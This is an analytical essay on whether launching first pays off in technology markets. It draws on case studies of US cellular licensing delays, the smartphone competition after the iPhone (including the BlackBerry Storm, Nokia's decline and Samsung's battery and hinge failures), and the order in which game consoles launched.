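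In the United States one side backed TDMA, in which several phones share a channel by taking turns many times a second. The other side backed CDMA, in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once and the network tells them apart using codes. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* says that the two sides argued for years over which would carry more calls, causing significant delay. American operators eventually adopted both. The FCC also required new systems to support the old analogue standard, which made those systems more complex.

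Europe began from a worse position. Its countries had incompatible analogue systems, some on different frequencies, so people could not use one phone across the continent. The Europeans set aside new frequencies and agreed on one digital standard, GSM, which is a form of TDMA. Manufacturers still competed to sell phones, and operators still competed for customers. The shared standard also gave GSM a network effect, since each country that joined made a GSM phone useful in one more place. Operators elsewhere could see that the Americans were still arguing, which probably helped GSM spread.

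In this contest, rivalry slowed some developers down, and an agreement helped others move ahead. The American dispute did have one benefit. If the FCC had imposed TDMA early on, CDMA might not have been developed further. Instead, American companies gained a strong position in CDMA, and the next generation of networks widely used it.

### How the cell phone does on the four tests

The cell phone passes the test of entry. So many companies applied for the second licence in the big cities that the FCC could not compare all their plans. It urged the applicants to form partnerships, and it awarded licences in smaller cities by lottery. The winners included the telephone company MCI and the Washington Post.

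The rush for licences came late, though, because for years few people in the industry saw how much cellular service would be worth. Around the time of its break-up in 1984, AT&T predicted that cellular service would have about 1 million American subscribers in 1999. It already had 42 million by the end of 1996.

Competition had a mixed effect on the speed of development. Motorola worked frantically for three months in the winter of 1972–73 in direct response to AT&T. But for the next ten years, working faster could not bring the launch forward, and the pace depended mainly on the FCC.

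There is little sign that Motorola or AT&T cut corners. Motorola's 1973 prototype was fragile, but the company built four more generations of the phone, each with fewer parts, before it had one to sell. AT&T also had years to test its network in Chicago. Customers complained of poor reception indoors, but that was because early networks had few cells.

The best evidence concerns the penalty for opening late. The FCC reserved one licence in each city for the local telephone company and one for an outsider. The outsiders argued that the telephone companies would capture the market permanently if they opened first. Engel writes that the FCC accepted this argument and held the telephone companies back. Even so, Hausman reports that the telephone companies usually opened a year or two before their rivals, except in Boston and Washington, where regulators made them wait.

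This was close to a natural experiment, since the outsiders were late mainly because of the FCC's procedures, not because they were worse at building networks. Hausman found that the head start did no lasting harm to competition. By 1996 the late starter had clearly overtaken the early one in many cities by offering packages that suited customers better.

Under these rules, however, a company lost unusually little by waiting. A late starter knew that its licence was safe and that only one rival could get ahead of it. It could also sign up customers before its own network was ready by reselling the telephone company's service under its own name. A company without those protections might have lost much more by waiting.

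### A limit that bound everyone, and what it cost

For most of the 1970s, American companies had a working design for cell phones but did not launch them. None of them fell behind another by waiting, because the FCC's refusal applied to them all. Motorola did not have to trust AT&T to wait. People who propose rules binding all AI developers hope for the same effect. The FCC, however, delayed cell phones because it could not decide who should have the frequencies, not because it wanted to slow the technology down for safety.

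Users paid for the delay. To estimate how much, Hausman used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993 to work out what cellular service was worth to customers beyond what they paid. He then asked how much they would have gained in 1983 if the service had already existed for ten years. In 1994 dollars, his answers for that single year were:

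- $49.8 billion, if prices and demand had been the same as in 1994
- $33.5 billion, if prices had been 50 percent higher
- $16.7 billion, if prices had been 50 percent higher and demand half as great

Hausman estimated the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had earlier estimated it at about $85 billion.

These totals are probably too high. Rosston objected that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so the price of phones in the 1970s would have exceeded their 1994 price by far more than 50 percent. Engel recalls that when Bell Labs was planning its system, the first simple microprocessors were still in the laboratory. A service launched in 1973 would probably not have had millions of customers within a few years.

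Tokyo's network shows that a commercial service was possible by 1979, so technology can't explain the last four years of the American delay. Hausman's lowest estimate of the yearly loss, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion. The real loss would have been smaller, because a new service starts with few customers, but it could still have been billions of dollars. Ariel Pakes, another economist who commented on the paper, disliked much of Hausman's method but found his lower estimates believable.

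The delay may also have benefited users. If the FCC had acted on its decisions of 1974 and 1975, each city would have had a single cellular operator, and Rosston argued that any estimate of the cost of the delay should allow for this. A monopoly might have charged more for years. But Bell argued at the time that one operator with all the frequencies could serve each customer for less than half the cost, and *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* calls that argument correct. Customers might not have received any of the saving, however.

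The limit also applied only in the United States. It kept American companies from getting ahead of one another while Japanese and Nordic customers were already making calls. Hausman thinks the FCC might have taken even longer to decide without pressure from those foreign networks.

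## What did the iPhone set off among phone makers?

Unlike the cellular companies, which had to wait for the FCC, smartphone makers could launch whenever they liked once they had the right parts and a phone network willing to carry their product. Several launched between 1994 and 2006, and none hurried much. Then Apple showed the iPhone in January 2007, and within about five years the two companies that had led the market were struggling badly.

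### Smartphones before 2007

IBM's Simon went on sale in the United States in August 1994. It had a touch screen and could send email and faxes, but it weighed more than a pound and its battery lasted about an hour in use. IBM sold roughly 50,000 and dropped it after six months. Nokia followed in 1996 with the Communicator, a phone that opened to show a keyboard. In 2002 Research In Motion (RIM), which made the BlackBerry, added calls to its email devices. The same year Microsoft put a version of Windows on phones, and Handspring, which Palm later bought, released the Treo.

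So rivals did enter the market, but over eight years, and they mostly sold to different customers. RIM, for example, sold to companies whose staff relied on email, while Nokia was strongest outside the United States. By 2007 smartphones still made up only about a tenth of phones sold worldwide.

Google entered the phone business before Apple unveiled the iPhone, buying a small company called Android in 2005. Rich Miner, one of Android's founders, said in 2022 that Google had worried Microsoft would dominate phones as it had personal computers, Digital Trends reports. Fear of a rival did bring Google into the market, though its main rival turned out to be Apple, not Microsoft.

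### What Apple changed

The first iPhone lacked features that other phones had, including the ability to run outside software and 3G, the faster mobile internet that Nokia's N95 already offered. But it had a large touch screen and an operating system adapted from Apple's computers, and it sold to people who had never wanted a smartphone. Other companies saw from those sales how large the market might be.

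Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with about 500 programs and had about 50,000 a year later. The store added a network effect between phone buyers and app developers. Matching Apple's phone was no longer enough for a late rival, which also had to persuade thousands of other companies to write software for its own phone.

The iPhone also put pressure on phone networks. In the United States, only AT&T could sell it, and AT&T was taking customers from other networks. Those networks, which bought phones from the phone makers, wanted a competing phone quickly.

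### Google's two phones

When Apple announced the iPhone, Google was developing two phones. The Sooner had a keyboard and no touch screen, much like a BlackBerry, while the Dream had a touch screen. People who worked on them disagree about what happened next.

The best-known account comes from Fred Vogelstein's book *Dogfight*. In it, the engineer Chris DeSalvo recalls thinking "We're going to have to start over," a line quoted in *Apple’s iPhone forced Google’s Android team to ‘start over’* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013). According to Vogelstein, as quoted by the technology site OSNews, Google's Android team then made the Dream its priority and delayed its launch by a year, to the autumn of 2008.

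Dianne Hackborn, who joined the Android team in early 2006, disputes this in OSNews' *Sooner prototype dropped well before the iPhone announcement*. She says the two phones ran basically the same software and that none of the parts she worked on changed much because of Apple. Google released a version for developers in November 2007 with the main parts in place, and she thinks nobody could have written all of that since the iPhone's announcement in January. She also believes Google had already decided to drop the Sooner, because its hardware would have been ready long before the software. But she admits she doesn't remember the exact dates.

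Miner's account lies between the two. He says Google cancelled the Sooner after the iPhone launch, but that the Dream's design changed little from a picture made five months before the launch. Andy Rubin, who ran Android, reportedly reacted to Apple's presentation by saying he guessed they wouldn't ship "that phone". PhoneArena's *Google didn't have to "start over" with Android because of the iPhone* points out that he could easily have meant only the Sooner.

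Most likely, Android's foundations predate the iPhone, and Apple's launch led Google to drop the Sooner. If so, Google responded to a rival by giving up the phone it could have sold first. Someone looking only for an earlier launch date would miss this response.

Google also depended on the networks. Fortune's *Android vs iPhone this is where the pain happens* reported in June 2008 that Verizon and AT&T, which together had 54 percent of the American market, had turned Android down. T-Mobile had agreed to sell an Android phone but would not have one before the last quarter of the year. The Taiwanese company HTC built the phone, called the Dream, which still had a slide-out keyboard. T-Mobile began selling it as the G1 in October.

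### The BlackBerry Storm

Verizon wanted a phone to compete with the iPhone, and RIM's co-chief executive Mike Lazaridis sold it the Storm, RIM's first touchscreen phone. Lazaridis hated typing on plain glass, so the Storm's whole screen moved and clicked when pressed.

RIM had less than a year between its executives first holding a prototype and Verizon's target launch date, according to PhoneArena's *A book to be released on May 26th shares the inside story*. It missed a planned October launch and only just got the Storm out on 21 November 2008, a week before the Black Friday sales. Digital Trends' *Buggy Storms were Pushed out the Door*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the two companies cut necessary development time to meet that date. Fierce Network, drawing on the same investigation, reports that they knew the operating system still had serious stability problems.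 Jim Balsillie, one of RIM's co-chief executives, attributed the bugs to the normal smartphone product cycle.

RIM clearly cut corners here, and competition from Apple was fairly clearly part of the reason. If Apple had never made a phone, RIM would still have wanted to catch the Christmas season, but it probably would not have been trying to finish an unfamiliar kind of phone in under a year.

The Storm sold well at first. RIM sold 500,000 in the first month and about a million in two months. The Christian Science Monitor's *BlackBerry Storm* compared the first-month figure with 2.4 million iPhone 3Gs in that phone's first full quarter at AT&T. Silcoff and McNish's *Short-Circuited* recounts that customers then found that the browser was very slow, the corners of the screen responded badly and the phone often froze. In the spring of 2009 Verizon's chief marketing officer, John Stratton,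 told RIM that virtually every phone in the first batch of about a million needed replacing, and that many of the replacements were coming back too. He wanted close to $500 million, but Balsillie refused and instead offered free repairs and upgrades, which cost RIM more than $100 million.

Stratton was asking for money when he gave that figure. Gizmodo notes that Verizon said publicly in 2009 that returns were below 10 percent. But Verizon had reason to give the public a low number, because its contract obliged it to take the Storms it had ordered and it still had to sell them. The two figures may also cover different things, because a customer who swaps a broken phone for a working one hasn't necessarily returned it for good. RIM's return rates before the Storm were as low as 3 percent.

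Haste was only part of the reason for the failure. RIM fixed the bugs for the Storm 2 in late 2009, but it still sold poorly. Lazaridis gave up the clicking screen only in early 2010, when AT&T asked him to leave it out of another phone. He had also underrated the iPhone, though for a sound technical reason. RIM thought the networks could not carry the traffic it would create, Jacquie McNish says in WNYC's *The Epic Rise And Fall Of BlackBerry*. By 2009 iPhone users were straining AT&T's network, and Consumer Reports ranked AT&T worst for dropped calls, but people kept buying iPhones.

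For Christmas 2009, Verizon put its marketing behind the Droid, a Motorola phone that ran Android. The Droid became the iPhone competitor that Verizon had been looking for. Nobody can know whether Verizon would have waited for a better Storm, but it did adopt a phone that went on sale almost a year after the Storm. RIM's standing with Verizon suffered mainly because of the Storm's faults.

### Nokia's managers

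Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007. The best study of its decline, Vuori and Huy's *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), found that the company had noticed the threat from the iPhone. The study drew on 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and some outside experts. Nokia had good specifications of the iPhone about a year before the launch. Its chief executive brought up touch screens in every meeting of the executive group, according to someone who worked closely with him.

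Top managers feared Apple, Google and the stock market, so they told their subordinates to deliver touch phones quickly. Middle managers had little fear of Apple, and many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G. They feared their bosses, with some reason, since the chairman was known for shouting at people in front of their colleagues. A manager who said a schedule was impossible could lose responsibilities to someone who promised to meet it.

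As a result, top managers heard that things were going well. One recalled that phones were always said to be one or two months away but came out a year or two late. It seems senseless to start a six-month repair of a phone's underlying software if the phone is two months away. Nokia therefore kept patching Symbian, its ageing operating system, while up to 50 product teams a year asked for changes to suit their own phones. MeeGo, the intended replacement for Symbian, also fell far behind.

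Nokia released the resulting phones over the next two years. Its first touchscreen phone, the 5800, came out in October 2008 and sold well, but a top manager thought it was about a year and a half late. The company's intended answer to the iPhone followed in June 2009, but another top manager called the phone, the N97, a "total fiasco" in quality. Nokia was more careful with the N8, delaying it after tests showed that it wasn't good enough, then testing it again. The N8 came out in October 2010, a year later than planned, and its software was still clumsier than its rivals'. By then Nokia had hired a new chief executive, who decided in February 2011 to use Microsoft's software.

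Pressure from a rival thus led Nokia's managers to demand faster work, and that demand slowed the work down. In the patent-race models, a firm chooses how fast to work and pays for that speed. Nokia spent heavily and pushed hard, but the shortcuts its engineers took to finish one phone made the next one harder to build.

Vuori and Huy did their interviews after the collapse, when a manager might have preferred to blame a climate of fear rather than his own judgement. To guard against this, they asked people at different levels about the same events and checked the answers against documents from the time. They showed their explanation to 23 informants, and 21 agreed with it. The study covers only one company, and they don't claim that fear was the only cause. Steve Jobs also feared his competitors and frightened his staff. Nokia's top team had no software engineers, though, and Vuori and Huy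 suggest that Apple avoided the same problem because Jobs understood the technology too well for anyone to mislead him about it.

### Palm and Microsoft start again

Palm replaced its old software completely. It announced the Pre in January 2009 and put it on sale that June, two years after the iPhone. Reviewers admired the Pre's new system, webOS, which let people flick between open programs like cards. But only Sprint, a smaller American network, sold the phone at first, and Palm's app store opened with a few dozen programs at most. Palm ran short of money and sold itself to Hewlett-Packard in 2010 for $1.2 billion. Hewlett-Packard stopped making webOS devices the following year.

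Microsoft took longer. Its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said in 2007 that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Windows Phone, a new system that could not run programs written for Microsoft's earlier phone system, reached customers in late 2010. Microsoft had far more money than Palm, and Nokia made phones for it from 2011. Microsoft also paid some developers to write apps, but many popular apps came late or never. Windows Phone's market share peaked at about 3 percent. Bill Gates said in 2019 that there had been room for only one system besides Apple's, and he called letting Google have that place his greatest mistake.

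These two cases are the best evidence from the smartphone market that waiting hurt phone makers. Both companies offered software that many reviewers liked, but both lacked apps, largely because developers had already settled on the iPhone and Android. Palm's case is less clear than Microsoft's, because a small company backed by one American network might have failed even if it had launched in 2007.

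### Samsung's batteries and hinge

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 is the most famous case of apparent haste, though it came long after the platforms had settled. The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before the iPhone 7, and some units caught fire. On 2 September Samsung announced a recall of about 2.5 million phones. By the middle of the month the US consumer safety agency had received 92 reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns. Samsung gave customers replacement phones with batteries from another supplier, but some of the replacements also caught fire. It abandoned the model in October and estimated the lost profit at more than $5 billion.

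Samsung and outside engineering firms announced the causes in January 2017. They found a different fault in each supplier's batteries:

- In the first supplier's batteries, the casing left too little room at one corner, which bent the electrodes and could cause a short circuit.
- In the second supplier's batteries, rough edges left by welding could pierce the material that separated the electrodes, and some batteries lacked insulating tape.

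Neither fault is evidence by itself that anyone rushed. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg reported in September 2016 that Samsung's managers had heard the next iPhone would have no major design changes. It said they brought the Note 7's launch forward and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung replied that it launches phones when they are ready. The dates support Bloomberg's account only weakly. Samsung unveiled the Note 7 eleven days earlier in the year than the previous model, but put it on sale only two days earlier.

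Ambition could explain the first fault as well as haste does, since Samsung had fitted a much larger battery into a slim phone. Haste better explains the second, because the bad welds appeared as the supplier raised its output to make batteries for the replacement phones. But Samsung needed those batteries quickly because of its own recall. The Note 7 shows that Samsung's testing was inadequate, and Samsung later added X-ray inspection and other battery checks. The claim that it skimped on testing to beat Apple is plausible but unproven.

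Samsung came close to admitting that it rushed the Galaxy Fold, its first folding phone. It planned to start selling the phone in April 2019 for $1,980. Days before the launch, screens failed on several phones it had lent to reviewers. Some reviewers had peeled off a layer that looked like disposable packaging, and in other phones dirt had got in through gaps near the hinge. Samsung postponed the launch to September and covered the gaps. DJ Koh, who ran its phone business, told The Independent that he had "pushed it through before it was ready".

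Samsung had a close rival in Huawei, which had shown its own folding phone days after Samsung showed the Fold. But Huawei postponed its launch from the summer to November, saying that it wanted more tests after seeing Samsung's trouble.

### Was it lateness or a weaker platform?

The market shares in the table are percentages of smartphones sold worldwide. Vuori and Huy collected the shares for 2007 and 2010. The later ones are approximate.

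| Company | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nokia | 49 | 34 | 3 | close to 0 |
| RIM (BlackBerry) | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Apple | 3 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Samsung | too small to list | 8 | 31 | 19 |
| HTC | 3 | 8 | 2 | close to 0 |

RIM's and Nokia's smartphone sales kept growing for several years after the iPhone appeared, then fell quickly. RIM's share was still growing after the Storm, and reached 21 percent in 2009. Nokia's share fell, but the market more than doubled between 2007 and 2010, so it sold many more smartphones in 2010 than in 2007. One of its managers recalled that the old keyboard models sold so well that people asked why Nokia should make touchscreen phones at all.

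Both companies had sold smartphones for years before Apple, and both released touchscreen phones in October and November 2008, at almost the same time as the first Android phone. But their software wasn't as good as Apple's. This delayed their good products, and by the time they had improved the software, developers were writing apps for other systems.

Comparing phone makers that used the same software helps to separate the two causes. HTC released the first Android phone in October 2008, and Samsung released its first in June 2009. In 2010 the two companies had equal market shares. Three years later, Samsung sold nearly a third of the world's smartphones and HTC was in decline. HTC's eight-month head start gave it no lasting advantage over a company that made its own screens and chips and spent far more on advertising.

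Being late therefore did great harm to companies with their own operating systems, but rather little to those that used Google's Android. Nokia could have used Android too, but its managers wanted to keep control of their software, and in 2011 the new chief executive chose Microsoft's software partly so that Nokia would not be one Android maker among many. Android might not have saved Nokia, since HTC and LG used it and lost their place anyway. Still, Nokia had that option, so it is hard to say that it lost simply because Apple was first.

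Nokia also survived as a company after giving up its phone business. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes a later study by Vuori and Huy, based on 120 interviews, of how Nokia's board drew up many alternative plans and changed the company's business. Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft and concentrated on network equipment. A small company with one product, such as Palm, had much less to fall back on.

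### Apple's late arrivals

Since 2007 Apple has often adopted features later than its rivals. It added 3G in July 2008, more than a year after Nokia's N95. It sold its first large phones in September 2014, three years after Samsung's first Galaxy Note, and its first 5G phone in October 2020, a year and a half after Samsung's.

Waiting to offer large screens did hurt Apple somewhat. In an internal presentation that became public in a 2014 court case against Samsung, Apple warned that customers wanted what it didn't have, chiefly bigger screens and lower prices. But after it introduced bigger screens, Apple sold 74.5 million iPhones in the last quarter of 2014, up from 51 million a year earlier. Many customers had evidently waited for Apple. The delay with 5G hardly mattered because few places had good coverage in 2019.

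Apple could wait largely because it owned one of the two surviving platforms. An iPhone owner who wanted a larger screen in 2012 had to give up apps and habits to get one. Apple's lateness with particular features is therefore poor evidence that a developer without such a position could safely wait.

Folding phones are the most extreme case. Apple's first, the iPhone Duo, went on sale on 23 October 2026, seven years after Samsung's Galaxy Fold. It cost $1,999, $100 more than Samsung's competing model, according to The National's *Apple to 'work hard' to fulfil iPhone Duo deliveries* (2026). New online orders soon had delivery dates in late January. International Business Times' *Apple Says It's 'Hard to Predict' When iPhone Duo Shortages Will Ease* (2026) reported that Apple's chief operating officer said in early November it was "really hard to predict" when supply would meet demand.

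The iPhone Duo seems to have sold out both because many people wanted it and because Apple had few to sell. International Business Times' *iPhone Duo Sells Out in Minutes as Shipping Dates Slip* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report from September that Apple was making only a few hundred a day. Apple doesn't publish sales of individual models, but Counterpoint Research expected sales of about 6 million in 2026, and a JPMorgan analyst expected Apple to ship about 8.5 million in the last quarter. Even the higher figure is a small part of the more than 200 million iPhones Apple sells in a year.

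Despite the long wait, the Duo was still unfinished in some respects. Mint's *The iPhone Duo launch kicks off a crucial few weeks for Apple* reports that some apps did not yet fill the unfolded screen, a problem only other companies' developers can fix. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that customers had returned only a very small percentage of Duos because of display faults, but that is the company's own figure, and the phone had been on sale for less than two weeks.

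Samsung has hardly suffered for releasing a folding phone first, even though that phone broke. It reported record orders for the folding phones it introduced in July 2026, two months before Apple showed the Duo. Samsung had seven years to improve its folding phones while Apple sold none, but such phones remained a small part of the market throughout.

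## Do game console makers race, and does the first to launch win?

Game console makers replace their machines with more powerful ones every five to eight years, and the industry calls each round a generation. Since much stays the same from one generation to the next, consoles come closer than the other technologies to a repeated experiment. In all five generations that began between 1989 and 2012, a later console outsold the first one to launch, though this depends on which machines one counts.

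### How console makers earn their money

A console is useless without games, and independent companies publish most of them. The console maker charges those companies a royalty on every copy they sell. *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle* (Clements and Ohashi, 2004) reports that royalties are the console makers' main income, and that people in the industry generally believe the makers sell the hardware at close to what it costs to build. Suppose a company loses $50 on each console and collects $10 per game. It breaks even on a customer who buys five games and profits from every game after that.

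Nintendo's results for April to September 2026 show how much games matter. Nintendo sold 37 percent fewer Switch 2 consoles than in the same months of 2025, but sales of games for the console rose 19 percent, according to VGC's *Nintendo Switch 2 sales have dropped 37%*. Gamereactor's *Nintendo earnings* (2026) reports that operating profit rose 49 percent, though a refund of American tariffs also helped.

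Consoles have a strong network effect between players and game studios, like the one between phone buyers and app developers. Adapting a game to a second console takes extra time and money, so a small studio may have to choose one console before many people own it. A console that launches a few months early could therefore attract more games, which would attract more players and widen its lead. Launching first should help console makers at least as much as it helps companies in other consumer businesses.

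The 3DO Company launched first in its generation, but with an unusual pricing model. It designed a console, let electronics companies such as Panasonic build it, and tried to attract studios by charging publishers a royalty of about $3 a game, roughly a fifth of what Nintendo charged. Panasonic received none of the royalties, so it had to make its profit on the console itself. The 3DO went on sale in 1993 at $699, two to three times the price of other consoles, and never took more than 2 percent of the American market.

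### Launch order and sales

The table uses American launch dates and worldwide lifetime sales. The figures for Sega's consoles and the 3DO are estimates.

| Generation | First major console | Its sales | Best seller | Its sales | First console's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | Sega Genesis, August 1989 | over 30 million | Super Nintendo, August 1991 | 49 million | 24 months |
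| Fifth | 3DO, October 1993 | 2 million | Sony PlayStation, September 1995 | 102 million | 23 months |
| Sixth | Sega Dreamcast, September 1999 | 9 million | PlayStation 2, October 2000 | 160 million | 13 months |
| Seventh | Microsoft Xbox 360, November 2005 | at least 84 million | Nintendo Wii, November 2006 | 102 million | 12 months |
| Eighth | Nintendo Wii U, November 2012 | 14 million | PlayStation 4, November 2013 | 117 million | 12 months |
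| Ninth | Xbox Series X and S, November 2020 | unpublished | PlayStation 5, November 2020 | 84 million by September 2025 | 2 days |

This seemingly strong case against launching first is weaker if we count different machines. If the Dreamcast sold too few units to count as a major console, the PlayStation 2 was the first of its generation. It launched 13 months before Microsoft's and Nintendo's machines and became the best-selling console ever. One generation before the table begins, Nintendo's first console reached American shops several months before Sega's and won easily.

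Nintendo's Switch is the hardest console to assign to a generation. It came out in March 2017, midway between two generations, and had sold 157.2 million units by September 2026. If it belongs with the Wii U and the PlayStation 4, it replaces the PlayStation 4 as that generation's best seller, and it launched 52 months after the first console, the Wii U. But the Switch also competed with the PlayStation 5 for more than four years. If it counts as part of that generation, it launched first, by 44 months, and sold the most.

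Even if the table is accurate, five generations is a small sample. If three equally good companies had competed each time and launch order had made no difference, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance that the first to launch never took the top spot.

Most of the companies that launched first were already in a weak position. Sega had lost badly to Nintendo before it launched the Genesis, and to Sony before it launched the Dreamcast. 3DO was a newcomer. Microsoft's first Xbox had sold far fewer units than the PlayStation 2. Nintendo had won the previous generation when it launched the Wii U, but Wii sales had fallen by more than half from their peak. A company whose console sells well has a reason to keep selling it, as the theory of patent races would suggest, while one with a failing console has little to lose by replacing it. The early launchers may therefore have done poorly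 because of the same problems that made them launch early.

### Sega's surprise launch of the Saturn

Sega had told American shops and studios that its Saturn would go on sale on 2 September 1995, a week before the PlayStation. On 11 May, at the first E3 trade show in Los Angeles, the head of Sega's American branch, Tom Kalinske, announced that the Saturn was already in shops for $399. Kalinske has since said that Sega's managers in Japan insisted on the early launch over his objections. Sony kept its September launch date. Later on 11 May, Steve Race, who ran the PlayStation business in America, announced on stage that the console would cost $299.

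Sega had only about 30,000 consoles ready and sent them to four retail chains. Walmart and Best Buy got none, and KB Toys was so angry that it stopped selling Sega's products. Other studios had timed their games for September, so Sega had published almost every game that Saturn owners could buy that summer.

Clements and Ohashi's figures imply that Sega sold about 230,000 Saturns in the United States in 1995. Sony sold more than 500,000 PlayStations there that year, although the PlayStation was on sale for only half as long.

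The shortage of games didn't last, so it can't explain the whole difference. By the same study's count, each console had about 17 games in 1995. In 1996 the Saturn had about 114 and the PlayStation about 138, but the PlayStation sold almost three times as well. The count doesn't account for differences in the games' quality. The Saturn also cost more, at an average of $370 in 1995 against $302 for the PlayStation. And it was hard to program, because Sega had given it two main processors, reportedly after learning how powerful the PlayStation would be.

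In Japan the Saturn launched on its announced date, eleven days before the PlayStation, and sold nearly 6 million consoles, well over half of its worldwide total. Sony still sold far more there. So Sega would probably have lost in America without the surprise launch, but by a smaller margin. Launching four months early brought in few customers and lost Sega the goodwill of the shops and studios it needed.

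### Microsoft's year without rivals

Microsoft launched its first Xbox a year after the PlayStation 2 and sold about 24 million. Its managers decided to launch the next one before Sony's. The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005, a year before the PlayStation 3 and the Wii.

Many Xbox 360s soon stopped working and showed three red lights, which players called the Red Ring of Death. Repeated heating and cooling broke connections around the chips. In July 2007 Microsoft extended the warranty to three years and set aside more than $1 billion for repairs, or about $90 for every console it had shipped. SquareTrade, which sells warranties, reported in 2009 that 24 percent of the Xbox 360s it covered had failed within two years, compared with 10 percent of PlayStation 3s and 3 percent of Wiis.

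The best evidence that Microsoft cut corners comes from Dean Takahashi, a journalist who had written a book about the console. He reported in VentureBeat in 2008, citing people who had worked on the console, that engineers had listed serious problems in an August 2005 memo, including an overheating graphics chip. He also reported that about a third of the early machines failed their factory tests and that the engineers had too little test equipment, but that managers went ahead because they wanted the lead over Sony. If his sources were right, Microsoft cut corners as clearly as RIM did with its touchscreen phone.

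Microsoft still increased its share of consoles sold, from about 11 percent in the first Xbox's generation to about 31 percent in the Xbox 360's. Its games and devices division made its first annual profit the year after the repair charge. Most owners of broken consoles had them repaired and kept playing because they already owned the games.

It is harder to say how much of this gain came from launching early. Sony contributed to it by pricing the PlayStation 3 at $499 and $599, against $299 and $399 for the Xbox 360, and by building it around an unusual processor that studios struggled with. Sony's games business lost about $2 billion in the year to March 2007. Yet the PlayStation 3 eventually sold 87 million units, about as many as the Xbox 360. The sales penalty for launching later was therefore large at first but almost gone by the end, though the financial penalty may have lasted.

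Microsoft could have spent several more months on testing and still launched first. Sony had planned to release the PlayStation 3 in the spring of 2006, but a shortage of parts for its disc drive helped delay it until November. Microsoft didn't know Sony would be delayed, and it would have missed the 2005 Christmas season by waiting.

Microsoft shipped the consoles even though, unlike the biologists who rushed their work on protein structures, it would bear much of the cost of its haste. It probably didn't expect that cost to be so large, and liability can only make a company careful about harm it expects.

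### Nintendo leaves the contest over power

Until 2006, console makers had promoted each new console mostly on better graphics. Nintendo had done the same with the GameCube, which was roughly as powerful as its rivals and sold only 22 million units. For the Wii, it used an improved version of the GameCube's processor and left out high-definition graphics. It focused on a controller that sensed movement, so a player could swing it like a tennis racket. The Wii cost $249, and Nintendo said it made money on every one.

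The Wii launched two days after the PlayStation 3 and a year after the Xbox 360, but outsold both. Like the iPhone, it appealed to people who had never bought that kind of product. A rival's head start matters less to a company whose customers would not have bought from that rival anyway.

Sony and Microsoft responded slowly to the Wii. Sony had already put simple motion sensing into the PlayStation 3's controller. In late 2010, four years after the Wii came out, Sony released a motion controller much like Nintendo's, and Microsoft released Kinect, a camera that tracked the player's body. Neither company launched a new console early.

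Nintendo's choice of modest hardware hurt it later. The Wii was too weak to run many of the games that studios made for the other two machines, and many of its casual players moved on to smartphone games. Its successor, the Wii U, was also a modest machine with an unusual controller, and it failed even though it launched a year before its new rivals. Many shoppers thought it was an accessory for the Wii. Nintendo used modest hardware again in the Switch, which people could play on a television or carry around, and this time it succeeded. Nintendo had two of its greatest successes and one of its worst failures when it didn't compete on power, so that choice can't have decided the outcome by itself. But the Wii and the Switch show that a console maker could fall well behind its rivals in computing power and still win.

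### Why an early lead fades

In *Technological Leapfrogging* (2003), Melissa Schilling, who studies innovation at New York University, examined how newcomers overtook established console makers. In her account, buyers weigh a console's own quality, how many owners and games it has, and how many they expect it to have later. A late console can therefore win if it is much better than the old one and its maker persuades people that the games will come, whereas the 3DO failed despite its power.

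The contest between Sega's Genesis and the Super Nintendo shows that an early lead in customers can be a smaller advantage than it seems. *Network effects and competition* (Shankar and Bayus, 2003) distinguishes the size of a company's customer base from its strength, meaning how much each additional owner adds to demand. Sega had more customers, but Nintendo's customer base was stronger, which may explain how Nintendo caught up, although it still trailed slightly in the United States in 1995. According to Clements and Ohashi, the Genesis made up 58 percent of consoles sold in 1994 and the Super Nintendo 36 percent. In 1995 the shares were 43 and 38 percent.

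Launching first is also less useful when low prices win early buyers. Clements and Ohashi estimated that a 10 percent price cut raises a console's sales by about 19 percent in its first year but only about 5 percent in its seventh. An additional game raises sales only a little at the beginning, probably because early buyers need only a few good ones, and much more in the middle of the console's life. On average, 1 percent more games raised sales as much as a 2.3 percent price cut.

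The Nintendo 64 fits this pattern. It reached American shops in September 1996, a year after the PlayStation, and had about three games on average that year. Americans still bought about 1.8 million by the end of December, compared with 2 million PlayStations in all of 1996. But the Nintendo 64 used cartridges, which cost publishers more than Sony's discs and held less. By 1998 the PlayStation had about 480 games, compared with 84 for the Nintendo 64, and sold twice as many consoles. The year's delay did Nintendo little harm at first, but its choice of cartridges seems to have driven many studios away.

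A company that launches later can also slow a rival's sales by announcing its own console. Sony unveiled the PlayStation 2 in March 1999, six months before the Dreamcast reached America. Marchand (2016) notes in *The power of an installed base to combat lifecycle decline* that customers who expect a new generation may hold back their spending. American console sales fell by a third in 2000, from 12.2 million to 8.1 million. Some people may have been waiting for the PlayStation 2, but its scarcity at launch may also have reduced sales.

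#### Games on several consoles

The network effect has changed since the 1980s. Corts and Lederman (2007), in *Software Exclusivity and the Scope of Indirect Network Effects*, found that 88 percent of third-generation games came out on only one console, compared with 61 percent of sixth-generation games. Games had become much more expensive to create and cheaper to adapt for other consoles, so publishers wanted to sell each one to as many players as possible.

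As a result, one company's success began to help its rivals. A game might not be worth making for the Xbox alone, but sales to PlayStation 2 owners could make it profitable to release on both. In the fourth generation, a console got fewer games when rival consoles gained owners, but in the sixth generation it got more. Each additional owner of a rival console brought it about a quarter as many games as each additional owner of its own.

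Corts and Lederman calculated how ten more exclusive games for the PlayStation 2 would have affected it and its weaker rivals. With the network effects of the fourth generation, the extra sales would have attracted further games to the PlayStation 2 and driven some away from each rival. With those of the sixth, the PlayStation 2 would have attracted about half as many further games, and each rival would have lost less than a fifteenth as many. This probably helps explain why three console makers have survived since 2001, whereas Nintendo alone dominated the 1980s.

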